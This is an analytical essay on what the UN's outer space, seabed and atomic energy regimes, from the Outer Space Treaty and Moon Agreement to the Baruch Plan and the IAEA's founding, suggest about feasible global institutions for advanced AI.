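# What the UN's outer space, seabed and atomic energy regimes show about feasible global AI institutions

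## What can the General Assembly do, and in what sense did it create these regimes?

Governments, working through the United Nations, wrote worldwide rules for outer space, atomic energy and the deep seabed while the technology was still new. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim the Moon as territory or to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material to check that nobody is turning it into bombs. The International Seabed Authority, established in 1994, controls mining in the Area, the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Each of these belongs to a regime, meaning the treaty, institution and practice that together govern one subject.

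The outer space, seabed and atomic energy regimes all trace back to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. That makes them obvious precedents for a UN-anchored body for advanced AI. Here, "UN-anchored" means created by the UN or formally linked to it, and "advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. But the Assembly has few powers and did something different in each case, so the precedents are a weak argument for such a body until one knows exactly what the UN did.

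### What the Charter allows

Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it to member states, the Security Council or both. Article 11 extends this to the principles of disarmament, but requires the Assembly to refer any question of peace and security that needs action to the Council. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations about a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. Article 13 comes closest to a lawmaking mandate, by directing the Assembly to start studies and make recommendations that encourage the development and codification of international law. Article 14 lets the Assembly recommend ways to peacefully settle situations likely to harm relations among nations.

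The UN Charter mostly gives the General Assembly the power to recommend, and its resolutions do not bind anyone on matters outside the UN's internal administration. The main exception to this advisory role is money. Under Article 17, the Assembly approves the UN budget and divides the expenses among the members, and under Article 19, a state two years behind on its payments loses its vote in the Assembly.

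Under Article 18, important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and most others need a simple majority. No state has a veto, so the Assembly can pass a text over the objections of every state that would have to carry it out.

Article 22 lets the Assembly set up whatever subsidiary organs it needs, and it has often used this power to create committees. It also convenes treaty conferences, although Chapter IV does not mention them. It cannot compel states to accept inspection, so any inspectors it appointed would need a state's permission to enter.

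The Security Council, by contrast, has 15 members and can make decisions that all UN members have agreed to carry out under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, including decisions on sanctions and military force. These decisions need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block them.

### From resolution to law

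In principle, a General Assembly recommendation could become law through repetition alone. Besides treaties, international law includes custom, which forms when states follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). *Menace ou emploi d'armes nucléaires* (1996) was a hard test of this. In that advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered whether international law prohibits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly had declared their use illegal in 1961, and a large majority went on repeating the point each year and asking for a convention to ban it.

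The judges accepted that Assembly resolutions "may sometimes have normative value" as evidence of what states believe the law to be, depending on their content and how the Assembly adopted them. Several of the nuclear resolutions had passed despite many negative votes and abstentions, and a number of states still held firmly to deterrence. The judges also noted that the 1961 resolution derived its case against nuclear weapons from the general laws of war, which would have been unnecessary if a specific ban already existed. After thirty-five years of resolutions passed by large majorities, there was still no customary rule specifically banning nuclear weapons.

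The dependable way to create a regime is through a treaty, which often starts as a declaration. For outer space, this process took about four years. In 1963 the Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for space. According to *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a summary by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), the treaty that followed was largely that declaration with a few new provisions. A legal subcommittee considered the treaty in 1966, and the Assembly reached agreement on it the same year. Governments began signing it in January 1967, and it entered into force that October.

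Adopting a treaty only fixes its wording. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an organ such as the Assembly can adopt a text by resolution, or states can adopt it at a conference called for the purpose. Under Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a conference adopts a text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Negotiators may prefer consensus, which means that the text is adopted without a vote because no participant formally objects.

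States then sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, a state that has signed is not yet bound by its terms, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound. Between signing and ratifying, a government can win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. When it ratifies, a state may also attach a reservation, which exempts it from a particular provision, unless the treaty prohibits this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

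A treaty enters into force, becoming law for its parties, once enough states have consented to it. The negotiators decide what counts as enough. Many treaties require a set number of consents, and some also require the consent of particular states, so that none of those states is bound while its rivals are not. If the treaty doesn't specify a requirement, every negotiating state must consent, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect.

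Collecting ratifications for a treaty can take longer than writing it, as it did for the Vienna Convention. The Assembly called the conference by a resolution in December 1966, and delegates met for two sessions and adopted the text two and a half years later, in May 1969. Collecting the ratifications took more than ten more years, and the convention entered into force in January 1980.

Under Article 34 of the same convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that never consents to it. The main way around this rule is for a treaty provision to become customary law, which is slow and uncertain for the reasons seen in the nuclear case. A regime therefore depends heavily on the leading powers, the few states that hold most of the relevant technology when the treaty is negotiated. An Assembly majority cannot make these states join a regime or keep to it. Without them, a treaty governs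 mainly the states that have the least to regulate.

### Four routes

Of the three regimes, the Assembly came closest to writing the one for outer space. It had set up a standing Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, whose Legal Subcommittee worked on the treaty before the Assembly approved it.

For the seabed, the Assembly convened a conference of all states, the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea. The conference, not the Assembly, negotiated and adopted the 1982 convention, which covers much besides mining.

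President Eisenhower proposed the atomic agency in a speech to the Assembly in December 1953. A small group of governments led by the United States then drafted its statute outside the Assembly, and a larger conference approved it in 1956.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, followed much the same pattern, with a proposal inside the Assembly and drafting outside it. According to *Treaty on the non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a history of the negotiations, Ireland introduced a draft resolution in 1958 on curbing the spread of the weapons but did not press it to a vote. In 1959, again on Ireland's initiative, the Assembly suggested that a ten-nation disarmament committee consider the matter.

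The drafting took place in that committee's successor, the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which began meeting in Geneva in March 1962. It had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight others, though France left its seat empty. The major powers had decided among themselves to create it, and the Assembly accepted their decision by resolution. The United States and the Soviet Union mattered far more than the other members. The 1967 draft treaty left the article on international control blank because the two had not agreed on its wording, according to *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a chapter of that year's UN yearbook.

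The Assembly did consider the treaty seriously. In the United Nations record of the 1968 debate in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, the Finnish representative Max Jakobson noted that the discussion had lasted close to five weeks and that more than seventy delegations had spoken. The Assembly then commended the treaty, meaning that it recommended a text written elsewhere. Frank Aiken, the foreign minister behind the Irish initiative, seems to have accepted this arrangement. According to the Wilson Center, whose digital archive holds Irish papers on the negotiations, Aiken believed throughout the 1960s that once the two superpowers had a basic agreement, all states should sign it out of enlightened self-interest, and he opposed delay over the finer points.

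The remaining route failed when the Assembly tried it for atomic energy. In January 1946 its first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission*, set up a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy, eliminating atomic weapons and guarding against violations through inspection. The UN General Assembly voting record shows 47 of the 51 members in favour and none against. But the commission consisted of the members of the Security Council plus Canada, sent its reports to the Council, and took the Council's directions on security matters. The Assembly had put the commission under an organ where five states hold a veto, and the commission deadlocked.

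The General Assembly's role in creating these regimes varied. An Assembly committee worked out the space treaty, and the Assembly called the seabed conference. For the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Assembly was little more than the place where somebody raised the idea, and a smaller group wrote each text. Only the space treaty is therefore good evidence that the Assembly's own machinery can produce binding rules that the leading powers accept. The IAEA doesn't show what the Assembly can build.

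### What counts as success

Success has at least five tests, and a regime can pass some and fail others:

1. States adopted a text.
2. The text entered into force.
3. The leading powers joined.
4. The parties kept their obligations.
5. Other states or an institution could detect breaches.

Adopting a treaty does not ensure that it will enter into force or that every major state will join. A second Vienna convention, on treaties with international organisations, was adopted in 1986 but had not entered into force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999. The law of the sea convention is in force, but the United States is not a party to it.

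The last two tests are the easiest to confuse. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements, two of which show the difference. The Biological Weapons Convention is in force and the Soviet Union belonged to it, yet the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The convention has no formal process for inspection, so the other parties could not take the absence of reported violations as evidence of compliance. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, presents nearly the opposite problem. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, having already stopped inspections, and both governments stated that they would stay within the numerical limits. They may have done so, but without inspections neither could confirm the other's compliance as well as before.

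Verification covers the methods for establishing whether a state keeps its obligations, but not punishment. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA cannot itself act against a violator. Its board can refer the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

Three regimes are also too few to establish what caused the differences between them. The space treaty was agreed faster than the seabed convention. The number of parties may explain this, since only two states had large space programmes in the 1960s, while the seabed conference included nearly every government in the world. But the difference could also be due to the subject of the seabed talks, which included minerals and money, or to the decade in which they took place.

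The sample is also skewed, because all three subjects ended up with a lasting regime, and comparisons like this tend to omit proposals that failed in committee. The 1946 commission partly corrects for this, because it dealt with the same technology as the later IAEA and failed. But the two are not perfectly comparable, since the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946 and had one well before the IAEA was founded in 1957. The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. A single space treaty disproves the claim that rival superpowers never accept binding limits on a strategic technology, though it doesn't show why they accepted those limits.

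## How did outer space get a treaty within ten years of the first satellite?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and the Outer Space Treaty entered into force ten years and six days later. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for about four years over a committee and missile bases, then agreed on the main principles in 1963. They needed only seven months of 1966 to settle the treaty's text.

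### A committee without the Soviet Union

In August 1957 the United States proposed international inspection of rockets, because long-range missiles travel through space on the way to their targets. The Soviet Union tested such missiles instead and used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik.

On 13 December 1958, in resolution 1348 (XIII), the General Assembly set up a temporary Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space with 18 members. Only three were from the Soviet bloc (the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Poland), and all three boycotted the committee because they thought its membership favoured the West. India and the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria, also stayed away. The committee therefore began work on space law without the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite.

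The members who did attend warned of "serious problems" if states claimed exclusive rights over the Moon or planets, and suggested some form of international administration for them. But they gave the question no priority because they did not expect anyone to explore those bodies soon, as Dembling recounts in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (1997). The treaty did not include international administration.

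Resolution 1472 (XIV) of 12 December 1959 created a permanent committee of 24 members, seven of them from the Soviet bloc. That settled the membership, but the two sides still disagreed about how the committee should work, and it did not meet until late 1961. On 22 September 1960, President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that states give up claims to celestial bodies, keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, and let the UN verify every launch. The Soviet Union refused to discuss Western plans of this kind unless the United States removed its missile bases from other countries.

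Resolution 1721 (XVI) of 20 December 1961, which began as an American proposal, got the committee working. In it, the Assembly recommended two principles to all states: international law applies in space, and nobody may appropriate space or celestial bodies. The committee grew to 28 members and met again in March 1962, when its chairman announced that it would try to reach agreement without voting. Because the Soviet bloc was still a minority, this let the Soviet Union take part without the risk of losing a vote. It gave the United States the same protection. But it also let either country block any decision, and in 1962 the members agreed on scientific questions but on no legal ones.

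The deadlock over weapons ended outside the committee. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union then stopped tying space to the question of missile bases. On 17 October 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1884 (XVIII), which called on states not to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit. On 13 December it unanimously adopted resolution 1962 (XVIII), the Declaration of Legal Principles.

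Neither resolution was binding, but both had the support of the two governments they would restrain, which the Assembly's resolutions against nuclear weapons never had. Dembling regards the Declaration as evidence of customary law because the states exploring space had agreed on it more than two years before anyone drafted the treaty. UNOOSA describes the sequence, from legal studies to principles to treaties, as "gradual and evolutionary".

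### Seven months in 1966

The committee's Legal Subcommittee spent most of 1964 and 1965 on two narrower agreements, on rescuing astronauts and on damage caused by spacecraft. On 21 December 1965 the Assembly asked it to consider turning the general principles into a treaty as well, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

The urgency came from President Johnson. On 7 May 1966 he called for a treaty to keep the Moon open and peaceful, and two days later the American ambassador asked the committee's chairman to convene the subcommittee early. The Soviet foreign minister proposed four very similar principles on 30 May, and both governments submitted full drafts on 16 June. The talks opened on 12 July, the date the Americans had picked, in Geneva, the Soviets' choice of venue.

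Both countries were preparing to land people on the Moon, and the 28 delegations wanted rules in place before either succeeded. They agreed to settle only what was essential and leave the details of rescue and liability for later. The first three articles caused little argument, since they largely repeated the Declaration and resembled the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which had already frozen territorial claims on one continent. The harder questions, as Dembling describes them, came out like this:

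| Issue | American position | Soviet position | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Moon and other celestial bodies | All of outer space | All of outer space |
| Reports to the UN on space activities | Mandatory | Voluntary | Expected as far as "feasible and practicable" |
| Visits to stations on the Moon | Open at all times | Reciprocal, at an agreed time | Reciprocal, with advance notice |
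| Tracking stations in other countries | Each pair of states decides | Equal treatment for all space powers | Hosts must consider requests equally |
| Who may join | UN members and certain other states | All states | All states |
| Disputes | Settlement article | Settlement article | No provision |

A dispute over tracking stations nearly prevented the treaty. A space programme needs ground stations around the world to follow its spacecraft, and several countries already hosted American ones. The Soviet draft would have required any country that hosted one state's station to offer other states the same terms. Western delegates objected that this penalised countries for cooperating, while a state that hosted no foreign stations would owe nothing. The subcommittee adjourned its second round, in New York, without resolving the dispute. The two powers and the host countries then agreed privately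 that a host must consider each request "on a basis of equality" but can still refuse.

The two sides disagreed over who could join because the American wording would have excluded Communist China and East Germany. The United States gave way, on the understanding that sharing a treaty with a government did not mean recognising it. Neither side pressed its article on disputes, because earlier sessions had shown they could not agree on one.

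Dembling served on the American delegation and wrote thirty years later, so the account may present American motives too favorably. But it records substantial American concessions and cites the session records for several of them. Both governments appear to have cared more about having a treaty before the first landing than about most of its clauses.

The committee announced agreement on 8 December 1966, and the Assembly endorsed the text by acclamation on 19 December in resolution 2222 (XXI). Sixty states signed on the first day, 27 January 1967. The treaty needed only five ratifications to enter into force, but these had to include the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom.

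### What the treaty requires and what it omits

Article II forbids states to appropriate outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". An early Soviet probe had carried the Soviet flag to the Moon, but Moscow did not use this to claim territory, so neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had a claim to give up by 1967.

Under Article IV, states may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. States may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, and may not build military bases, test weapons or conduct military manoeuvres there. They may still use military personnel and equipment there for peaceful work.

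Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. This rule came from a dispute in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments and the United States wanted to allow private satellite operators. The compromise lets companies operate, but a government is always responsible for them, including for any damage they cause.

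The treaty has large gaps. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or, on the usual reading of "place" and "station", nuclear missiles that pass through space without entering orbit. Its rule about peaceful purposes applies only to celestial bodies, so armed forces can use satellites in Earth orbit. The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction" or "appropriation", and it does not mention debris.

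The treaty also creates no institution, so it has no inspectors, court or regular meeting of the parties. The space committee predates the treaty and belongs to the General Assembly, so it can recommend a reading of the text but cannot impose one. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler 2025), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, attributes the lack of an institution partly to timing. Treaties with regular conferences for developing their rules became common only in the 1970s, starting with agreements on wetlands and endangered species.

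By October 2025 the treaty had 118 parties, including every major spacefaring country. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that rivals will accept limits on a strategic technology, because the superpowers kept the missiles they depended on and gave up orbital nuclear weapons that neither had deployed and territory that neither had reached. Joining also did not require a state to pay anyone, share revenue or admit an inspector on Earth.

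### Why the Moon Agreement failed

The same committee, still working by consensus, produced four more treaties. Most spacefaring states joined the agreements on rescuing astronauts (1968), liability (1972) and registration (1975), but most did not join the Moon Agreement of 1979.

Much of the Moon Agreement repeats the Outer Space Treaty. The main addition is in Article 11, which declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, meaning that no state owns them and their benefits must be shared. Diplomats were applying the same principle to seabed minerals in those years. The parties to the agreement undertake to set up an international regime for lunar mining once mining is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably.

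The Assembly adopted the agreement in December 1979, but it did not receive the five ratifications it needed until July 1984. As of May 2024 it had 17 parties. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, and France and India signed but did not ratify. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012 and withdrew with effect from January 2024.

The agreement failed when governments had to decide whether to ratify it, so the negotiating process was probably not the cause. The committee had grown from 28 members to 47 by 1977, which may have slowed the talks, but it still reached consensus on a text.

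Few states may have joined the Moon Agreement because it commits them to share the proceeds of mining on terms that other governments will help write. That could cost the first state to mine there a great deal of money. Critics often blame the agreement's vagueness, because it leaves the mining regime for later negotiation. But the Outer Space Treaty is vague too, and governments joined it readily. A state with no plans to claim the Moon gives up little by accepting a loosely worded ban on doing so.

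American politics supports this reading. At Senate hearings in July 1980, the chief American negotiator, Neil Hosenball, defended the agreement and compared it to mining rights at home. Leigh Ratiner, speaking for the L5 Society, a group that promoted space settlement, attacked it as hostile to free enterprise and private property. The opponents won, and forty years later President Trump still called the agreement "a failed attempt at constraining free enterprise" in an executive order. But concern for free enterprise cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union had no private mining companies to protect and it stayed out as well. Both powers could reach the Moon before anyone else, so they had little reason to promise others a share.

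Timing is the most serious rival explanation. In 1966 both superpowers were close to landing on the Moon, and each wanted the other bound by the same rules. By 1979 the last Apollo landing had been seven years earlier, and a new lunar treaty offered them almost nothing beyond the old one. This probably explains some of the early indifference, but not why none of the main launching states has joined the agreement since interest in the Moon revived.

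The common heritage principle is therefore the most likely main cause, but the comparison can't fully isolate its effect because the urgency disappeared at about the same time as the principle appeared.

### Guidelines and the Artemis Accords

The committee has produced no treaty since 1979. It now has more than 100 members, and a single objection can still hold up a text. It has turned to nonbinding documents, beginning with principles on particular uses of space, such as television broadcasting by satellite. In 2019 it adopted guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities, including data sharing and debris. In interviews with Sandler, officials at several national space agencies acknowledged that they weigh costs against benefits when deciding how far to follow these guidelines.

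The United States dealt with lunar mining through national law instead of the UN. A 2015 law gives American citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. The United States argues that Article II permits this because taking minerals from the ground differs from claiming the ground. Russia and several developing countries regard extraction as appropriation in practice.

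In October 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that NASA and the State Department had drafted. The signatories affirm the Outer Space Treaty and accept the American reading of Article II. They also agree to coordinate "safety zones" around lunar operations to keep missions from interfering with one another. According to *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026), the principles apply only to governments and only to civil activities, so they do not cover military programmes.

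The Artemis Accords have gained signatories quickly. They had 67 in May 2026 (NASA, 2026), and Vietnam became the 78th on 28 October, according to *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026). Japan, India and France have signed, as have 12 of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties, including Australia and the Netherlands, even though the two texts differ on who should benefit from lunar resources.

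China and Russia have not signed. They argue that safety zones amount to appropriation, and they are building their own partnership around a planned International Lunar Research Station. Thailand, Senegal and Serbia belong to both groups.

Some scholars think the Accords could turn the American interpretation into customary law as more states sign. Sandler doubts it because the commitments are voluntary and far from universally accepted. The nuclear weapons case before the International Court of Justice supports that doubt. Resistance from states that relied on deterrence helped keep a custom from forming, and resistance from China and Russia could do the same for lunar mining. The Accords have given a large group of states a common practice, but they have not settled what Article II means for everyone else.

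### Sandler's conference of the parties

Sandler proposes a regular conference of the parties (COP) for the Outer Space Treaty, which has none. At a COP, a treaty's members review how the treaty is working, as they do at the annual climate conferences. The legal argument rests on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements among its parties about its meaning. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate conference may count as such agreements. If a space conference's decisions also counted, the conference could define the treaty's terms more precisely without governments having to ratify each decision.

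For example, Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for the interests of others but does not say what that involves. The parties could agree by consensus that it includes disposing of dead satellites, which would bring parts of the voluntary 2019 debris guidelines closer to being legally binding. Sandler would begin with subjects like debris, where governments mostly agree already, and add the supervision of companies, liability and the reporting of activities. Mining, safety zones and the definition of weapons of mass destruction would come later.

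Sandler drafts a new treaty article, Article XVIII, to create the conference. Any party may propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of the parties (60 of 118) accepts it, but only for the states that have accepted it. A conference meant to represent all the parties would eventually need nearly all of them to accept the amendment, especially the United States, Russia and China.

Sandler's proposal is awkward because the same paper describes amending the treaty as politically unrealistic. An amendment about procedure may be easier to pass than one about mining rights, but it would still need approval from national legislatures. To reassure governments, the draft article limits the conference to technical standards and best-practice guidelines and bars it from adding to the parties' obligations. But a state that disliked a decision could cite the same clause and treat the decision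 as advice.

Sandler acknowledges that any single party could block a decision, including the many that have no space programme, and that climate conferences have repeatedly weakened their texts to keep every party's support. Governments could avoid creating a new body by empowering the existing space committee instead, agreeing that its decisions count as agreements about what the treaty means. But some parties to the treaty do not sit on the committee, and they would have to consent to its speaking for them.

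## Why did control of atomic energy fail in 1946 and succeed in a narrower form by 1957?

The 1946 attempt to control atomic energy failed because the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to give something up first. By 1957 governments had dropped the aim of abolishing nuclear weapons and settled for an agency that would spread civilian nuclear technology and inspect how states used its help. This narrower plan succeeded because it didn't require either country to give up much.

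### Two plans in June 1946

The General Assembly's first resolution created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. The United States, Britain and Canada had suggested a commission in November 1945, and the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed on a draft resolution in Moscow the next month. The Assembly passed that draft unchanged, as Wu recounts in *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress. The Soviet Union had insisted on tying the Commission to the Security Council, and so to the veto.

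A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department asked a board of consultants to design a system of control. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the board, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In March 1946 the board concluded that inspection would not be enough if governments kept their own nuclear industries, because the early steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are the same.

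The consultants therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Governments could still do research and generate power under its licence. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages once the authority existed.

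Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the Commission, turned this report into the official American plan, which Williams (2005) calls revolutionary. He introduced it on 14 June 1946, telling the other delegates that they had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead". He left more of the mining to private companies than the consultants had wanted. He also added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

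Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal five days later. States would first sign a convention banning nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. The Commission would work out how to check compliance only after that. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether control or disarmament should come first, because either order left one side exposed. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium resources, which would have opened Soviet territory to outsiders while the United States went on making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have stopped the process after giving up very little. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have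 destroyed its bombs before any inspector could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Baruch and the Soviet government also disagreed about the veto. Baruch thought an agreement was worthless if a violator could block its own punishment. For the Soviet government, the veto was its main protection in an organisation where the West had most of the votes. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto mattered less than Baruch believed, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which did not depend on a vote. If they are right, the veto was the less important of the two disputes, although Baruch fought hardest over it.

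Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union waited for the outcome of the talks. In the summer of 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective international safeguards existed, but provided that a future treaty would override it. The United States, Britain and Canada also set out to buy nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and continued it throughout the talks.

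In December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions stopped it because the plan needed Soviet cooperation and the Security Council could not act without Soviet consent. The Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947.

That June the Soviet Union proposed that states report on their nuclear programmes and admit inspectors. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, compares this to the system that most states accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty twenty years later, except that the Soviet version would have covered the superpowers too. The United States and its allies rejected the proposal as too weak. The Commission reported a deadlock in May 1948 and suspended its talks in November 1949, about three months after the first Soviet nuclear test. The Assembly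 abolished the Commission at its 1951–52 session.

### Was agreement ever possible?

Fischer counts three chances to prevent an arms race before Baruch spoke. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the project called for an international agreement before anyone used the bomb. That September Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, advised President Truman to approach Moscow directly. Stimson warned that the Soviets would not take a proposal from a group of nations seriously, but Truman did nearly the opposite of what he advised. Fischer doubts, however, that Stalin would have accepted any of these offers.

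Zaidi and Dafoe go further and call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Some historians suspect that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda from the start, though Zaidi and Dafoe mention this only as an alternative view.

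Wu puts more of the blame on American diplomacy, for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union would need to accept it. This criticism is fair, but even a better plan would have required Stalin to stop a weapons programme he had just made a priority, so agreement in 1946 was very unlikely. The evidence can't settle whether an approach before Hiroshima would have changed Stalin's mind. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

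They draw nine lessons from the episode for later technologies, including AI. One is that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. In 1946, for example, the United States, which was then the only country with the bomb, proposed putting the world's most dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority.

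But Zaidi and Dafoe also found that support for such schemes can be tenuous and cynical. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, supported international control only after finding that the bomb gave him no advantage in negotiations with the Soviets. Baruch's plan was also easy to support because its stages would have required the United States to give up little at first. Zaidi and Dafoe add that policymakers mostly muddled through, with poor information and short-term aims, and that scientists had real influence over the proposals but could be accused of political naivety. They caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result.

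### Eisenhower's smaller offer

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. Officials in Washington had largely given up on nuclear disarmament, because it seemed too late to verify that neither superpower was hiding weapons or material. American companies were beginning to fear that British and Canadian firms would take the market for civilian reactors. Stalin died that March, so the new American president, Dwight Eisenhower, had different Soviet leaders to deal with.

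In a speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed an agency to which the nuclear powers would contribute uranium and fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb). The agency would store this material and lend it out for peaceful uses. Large enough contributions would gradually shrink the stockpiles available for weapons. Eisenhower argued that this could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with designing a worldwide inspection system.

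On 19 March 1954 the State Department gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of the agency. The Soviet government wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first, as it had in 1946. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected that power reactors produce plutonium, so spreading them would spread the means to make bombs. Molotov was right, and Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain this to the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent it, the best the Americans could offer was that "ways could be found".

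The United States told the Soviet Union on 1 May 1954 that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. According to *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), the United States also stated in a note that day that the proposal was not meant to control atomic weapons. This removed the dispute over whether the agency or disarmament should come first, since the agency would not deal with disarmament. By 22 September the Soviet government was willing to discuss peaceful uses separately.

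The prospect of going ahead without the Soviet Union also changed the agency's purpose. There was little point in locking up American material if the Soviets kept all of theirs. On 5 November 1954 the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, told the Assembly that the agency might work better as a "clearing house", arranging transfers between countries without holding the material itself. On 4 December the Assembly unanimously endorsed the creation of an agency. It left the drafting to the negotiators but asked them to keep other members informed and consider their views.

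On 18 July 1955, after eight Western governments had nearly finished a draft, the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs and reactor fuel. The timing suggests that the American threat to go ahead without the Soviet Union had some effect, because staying out would have left it with no say over the agency. But Fischer thinks an agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years, so the threat by itself might not have worked on him. The two powers were also competing for support by offering research reactors to allies and developing countries, and an agency run by the West would have given the United States another way to win them over.

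After the Soviet Union joined, the Americans partly returned to the idea of a bank, and the agency's founding treaty allows it to act as either a bank or a clearing house. In practice, the agency did little of either. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match what others gave, while Britain pledged only 20 kilograms. Many members of Congress preferred to supply countries directly so that they could choose who received American material. By the end of 1959, the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

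Bechhoefer and Stein correctly warned in 1957 that states would have little reason to use the agency if they could get better terms elsewhere. Eisenhower had hoped to reduce the nuclear stockpiles, but the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700.

### Eight states, then twelve, then eighty-two

Governments wrote the Statute in three rounds. The first group was the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. The last five or so were included mainly because they had uranium. Britain and the United States supplied the early drafts. The group planned to agree on a text, set up the agency and only then invite others to join. On 22 August 1955 the United States sent the draft to all 84 members of the UN and its specialised agencies, and 39 commented.

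Interest in the agency was rising fast. That same month about 1,500 delegates attended a UN scientific conference on atomic energy in Geneva, where France published its method for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Many governments came to believe that nuclear power would soon transform their economies. Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had already predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". These expectations proved far too optimistic, but they gave poorer states a reason to want an agency and a seat on its board.

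By then, American officials had serious doubts about whether inspection would work. One task force estimated that monitoring a single medium-sized chemical plant would take 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission's international division, asked whether the United States should abandon the whole policy. He concluded that it should not, because other suppliers would step in and care less about where the material went.

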